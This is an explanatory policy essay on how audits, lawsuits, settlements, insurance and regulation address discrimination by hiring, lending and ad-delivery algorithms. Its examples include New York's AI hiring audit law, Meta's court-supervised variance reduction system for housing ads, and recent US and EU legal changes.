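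Under the New York law, an independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category by dividing the category's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected category. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, so an employer with a bad result risks only bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law.

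Few employers published audit results or notices to candidates. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found audit results from five companies in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. These figures can't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers, and outsiders can't tell which.

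The city's definition makes this problem worse. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgment. For example, the law covers a tool if an employer ranks finalists by giving its score 40% of the weight and experience and an interview 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 33% for experience and 34% for the interview, it can argue that the law no longer applies, although the software still affects who gets the job.

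Employers can therefore choose which results the public sees. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools treat groups roughly equally, or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't cover them. If 50 of 100 employers had ratios below 0.8, but the only published audits came from 5 of the other 50, every published ratio would still be at least 0.8.

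Enforcement was also ineffective, according to the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies and reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

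A violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. If the department catches only one violation in 17, the expected cost is about $32,000. The chance of detection was probably even lower, because most employers were never reviewed. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

Even perfect enforcement would miss many harms. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A New York audit wouldn't measure such a disparity because it doesn't compare age groups. It also wouldn't show whether rejected candidates would have done the job well, or whether their rejection made a later model less accurate for people like them.

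### How Meta's housing advertisements became biased

A case against Meta over housing advertisements tested a more demanding remedy, a court-supervised numerical target for fairness. The case also shows how a product metric can cause unequal treatment that no one chose.

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, advertisements compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the score that decides the winner:

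$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. In an invented example, a landlord bids 10 and the advertisement's quality score is 0.05. If Meta predicts a 2% chance that one user will click and a 1.5% chance for another, the advertisement scores 0.25 for the first user and 0.20 for the second. A rival advertisement that scores 0.22 for both will be shown to the second user instead. If the predictions are lower on average for one race, fewer people of that race will see the landlord's advertisement, even though the landlord wanted to reach everybody.

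Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics exposed the problem from outside the companies. One team, led by Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski, bought pairs of advertisements with the same budget and target audience, so any difference in who saw them came from Meta's system. In their 2019 results, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was about 85% women, while the audience for timber industry jobs was more than 90% men. Later studies found similar differences in employment and education advertisements.

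In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case the same day. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, not to offer housing advertisers targeting options based on protected characteristics, and to build a system that reduced racial and other disparities in ad delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054. Reuters (2022) reported that this was the legal maximum, that Meta denied wrongdoing, and that the company had faced complaints about discriminatory advertising since 2016.

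The penalty equals about 18 seconds of Meta's 2025 revenue, so it can't have deterred the company much. The required change to the product mattered much more.

### The variance reduction system

Meta's new system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people who could have seen it. For each group g, the eligible ratio is the group's share of all advertisements recently shown to the target audience, and the delivery ratio is its share of the times this advertisement appeared. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

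$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\,\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\,\right|.$$

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but the advertisement appears to men 40% of the time and women 60%, the variance is 10%, so the system would need to move a tenth of the appearances from women to men. The system measures the variance repeatedly while the advertisement runs, and a machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid for particular users to reduce it. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

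The settlement sets a target for the percentage of advertisements that stay below a variance of 10% or 5%, not a limit for every advertisement. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews the system, gives the following May to August 2024 results for housing advertisements that appeared more than 1,000 times.

| Variance limit | Target share of advertisements | Reported share |
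|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its slightly lower targets for advertisements that appeared at least 300 times, though sometimes narrowly. For an earlier period, Guidehouse reported that 81.3% of these advertisements stayed below the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

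Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used aggregated figures that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also used artificial data to check Meta's sampling and its method of estimating race. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate had to be before Meta counted it, but considered Meta's threshold reasonable. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the government's consent. Guidehouse doesn't test the system by buying its own advertisements.

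Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of advertisements. They budgeted $20 per advertisement, so the main experiment cost at most $1,440 in advertising. In each pair, they labelled one copy as a housing advertisement, which turned the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests that measured it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This is strong evidence that a legal target changed the product, though the researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios from their own results.

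### What the housing settlement leaves out

The settlement counts how many times an advertisement is shown rather than how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement for a flat shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced, even though it reached 100 times as many men as women.

The 81% target for race also counts each advertisement equally, so Meta could meet it while leaving 19% of advertisements with a high variance. Using data on 2024 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues estimated that the exempt 19% would account for 78.9% of all appearances if they were the largest campaigns. There is no evidence that Meta chose exemptions this way, but the targets allow it. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would prevent it.

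The most serious problem is that a company can achieve balance by showing opportunities to fewer people. In the 36 tests, turning the system on reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%. In four of six tests with a hair product advertisement, both compared groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Fairness therefore didn't require reaching fewer people, although their tests used small budgets and audiences from a single state.

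The settlement also doesn't cover whether anyone found a home. An advertisement can reach all groups equally and still lead to a landlord who discriminates. The system compares delivery with the audience the advertiser chose, so it won't correct an audience that was unbalanced from the start.

Meta chose to extend the system beyond housing. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the housing system had met its agreed standards and sets out plans to expand it. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair-product advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of its audience. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any label. The sample is small, with one advertisement run three times for each label, but it suggests that Meta applied the same idea much more weakly where no court had set a target.

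According to the Justice Department, the court's supervision would last until June 27, 2026, about three and a half years after the two sides agreed on the targets. A harm that takes several years to appear could easily emerge after such supervision ends.

### American law on unintended discrimination

Most of the harms that product metrics don't capture are unintended, so a law against deliberate discrimination would not cover them. The most relevant legal doctrine in the United States is disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without an adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The hypothetical lender's new model accepts 44% of group Y and 74% of group X, a ratio of 0.59. If the groups were defined by race, a plaintiff could use this gap to challenge the model, and the lender would have to show a legitimate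 business need for it. The plaintiff might still win by showing that another model would meet the same need with a smaller gap.

Federal policy has moved away from this doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its credit rules. Disparate impact has been in employment statute since 1991, and an order to agencies doesn't repeal it. The Supreme Court also recognised it in housing law in 2015. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring cases in these fields, but they usually have less access to a company's data than a federal investigator does. If the policy change cut the chance of a penalty in the earlier example from 10% to 5%, the penalty would have to double to about $4 billion to have the same effect.

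Colorado had planned to go further than federal law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year, but it never took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, notes in *Colorado's AI Landscape* that the state's attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the old law over the summer, and that a federal executive order against state AI laws had added to the uncertainty.

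Colorado's new AI law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must instead tell people about automated decisions and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The advocacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries and that people can't sue under it because only the attorney general can enforce it.

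This changes which harms are legally risky for the lender to neglect. If the new law covers the lender, an applicant refused because of a stranger's bankruptcy could use the law's right to correct inaccurate information. The gap between groups X and Y would be much harder to challenge, because each person's data could be correct. Under the old law, the lender would have had to look for that gap itself.

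### Lawsuits over automated hiring

The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in an age-discrimination case in 2023. According to the federal complaint, an applicant applied twice with the same details but different birth dates, and got an interview only when she seemed younger. A pair of applications like this can easily expose a fixed age limit, but it would take hundreds of pairs to detect a model that slightly lowers older applicants' scores.

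A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, could have much wider effects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that Workday's software led employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 nationwide. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

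Group claims against a vendor can address harms that are too small for individual lawsuits. Few people would sue over a lost chance at an interview if that chance was worth $500 to them. But if the same software affected a million people this way, a combined claim could be worth $500 million. Such a claim would also give the vendor a reason to check for disparities that no single employer is large enough to notice.

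From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply new liability rules that treat software as a product. People harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. However, the rules cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a refused loan or job. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to help people sue over AI, which could have made discrimination claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

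### Which harms each kind of pressure reaches

Insurance could in principle influence a company sooner than a lawsuit, because the insurer sets its price before anything goes wrong. Suppose the lender's matching software causes 200 extra bankruptcy errors a year, 2% of the victims sue and each case costs $50,000. The expected cost is $200,000 a year, and an insurer that understood the problem might charge that much less to a lender with better software. Because it would see claims from many lenders, the insurer could also recognise a pattern that looked like bad luck to each of them. But applicants with thin credit files don't sue, because they can't tell which refusal hurt them, and an insurer that expects no claims from them has no reason to investigate what happened to them.

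Incident reports can help regulators find a fault that affects several companies. If ten lenders each report one mix-up between people with the same surname, a regulator who reads all ten reports may trace the errors to one supplier. Incident reports are less useful for detecting a gap in acceptance rates that widens slowly, because there is no single event that anyone would naturally report.

| | Large gap between groups at launch | Feedback loop over several years | Rare but serious error |
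|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Good, if the auditor gets the data and the employer can't opt out | Possible, if auditors follow people who were refused | Poor, unless they test for it directly |
| Lawsuits | Good where the law recognises disparate impact | Poor, because the cause is hard to prove | Possible, if the victim learns of the error |
| Insurance | Depends on lawsuits | Very poor | Good where claims recur across companies |
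| Incident reporting | Poor | Poor | Good, if someone recognises the error |

None of these measures addresses the feedback loop well. The best prospect is probably a duty to monitor, such as the one in Article 72 of the AI Act, if regulators interpret it to cover people the system turned away.

### Cost, timing and box-ticking

Opponents of these laws argue that compliance is expensive and protects large companies from competition. A fairness review that costs $300,000 a year comes to 15 cents per applicant for a lender with 2 million applicants and $30 for one with 10,000. The objection is strongest against detailed paperwork and weaker against a simple comparison of acceptance rates, which costs little for a company of any size. The EU has partly accepted the objection by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies in the 2026 amendment, according to the Future of Life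 Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Lawmakers could also base duties on the number of people a system affects, since a small vendor's software may screen millions.

Another objection is that the law shouldn't impose standards that nobody has worked out. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first. Mandating the wrong measure could also do harm. A law that required equal acceptance rates could push lenders to make loans that leave borrowers worse off, as the model by Liu and colleagues showed. But a law can require a company to measure several outcomes and explain the results without telling it which number to equalise. The housing settlement also suggests that a regulator and a company can agree on workable targets within about six months, although outsiders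 who tested the system in use found serious gaps in those targets.

Delaying regulation has its own drawback, because companies respond to rules they expect. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of scrutiny often leads companies to write policies, assign staff and set money aside, and that practitioners use it to win support from managers. This fits the experiment in which managers who had just read about AI regulation gave more weight to discrimination. The EU postponed its rules for credit and hiring by 16 months, and Colorado repealed its law weeks before it was due to take effect. A manager who prepared early for either deadline spent money that a slower competitor saved, and may reasonably wait next time.

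The best-supported objection is that companies will comply on paper without changing what they do. Deng and colleagues compare AI rules with American anti-discrimination law, under which companies set up personnel procedures that courts came to accept as evidence of good conduct, even where working practices hadn't changed. A later study found the same pattern in privacy law. New York's audits show that a disclosure rule achieves little when companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. Deng and colleagues warn that exhaustive reporting requirements can make the problem worse, and they recommend requiring companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found.

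Replacing paperwork with a numerical target doesn't fully solve this, since Meta met its targets while its system showed opportunities to fewer people. Regulators could make evasion harder by testing products themselves, as Imana and colleagues did for less than the price of a laptop. Lenders are much harder to test from outside, because fake loan applications may be illegal and need a realistic credit history. A regulator would need the power to take a random sample of applications the lender refused and have its model score them again with the group's characteristics or the disputed record changed.
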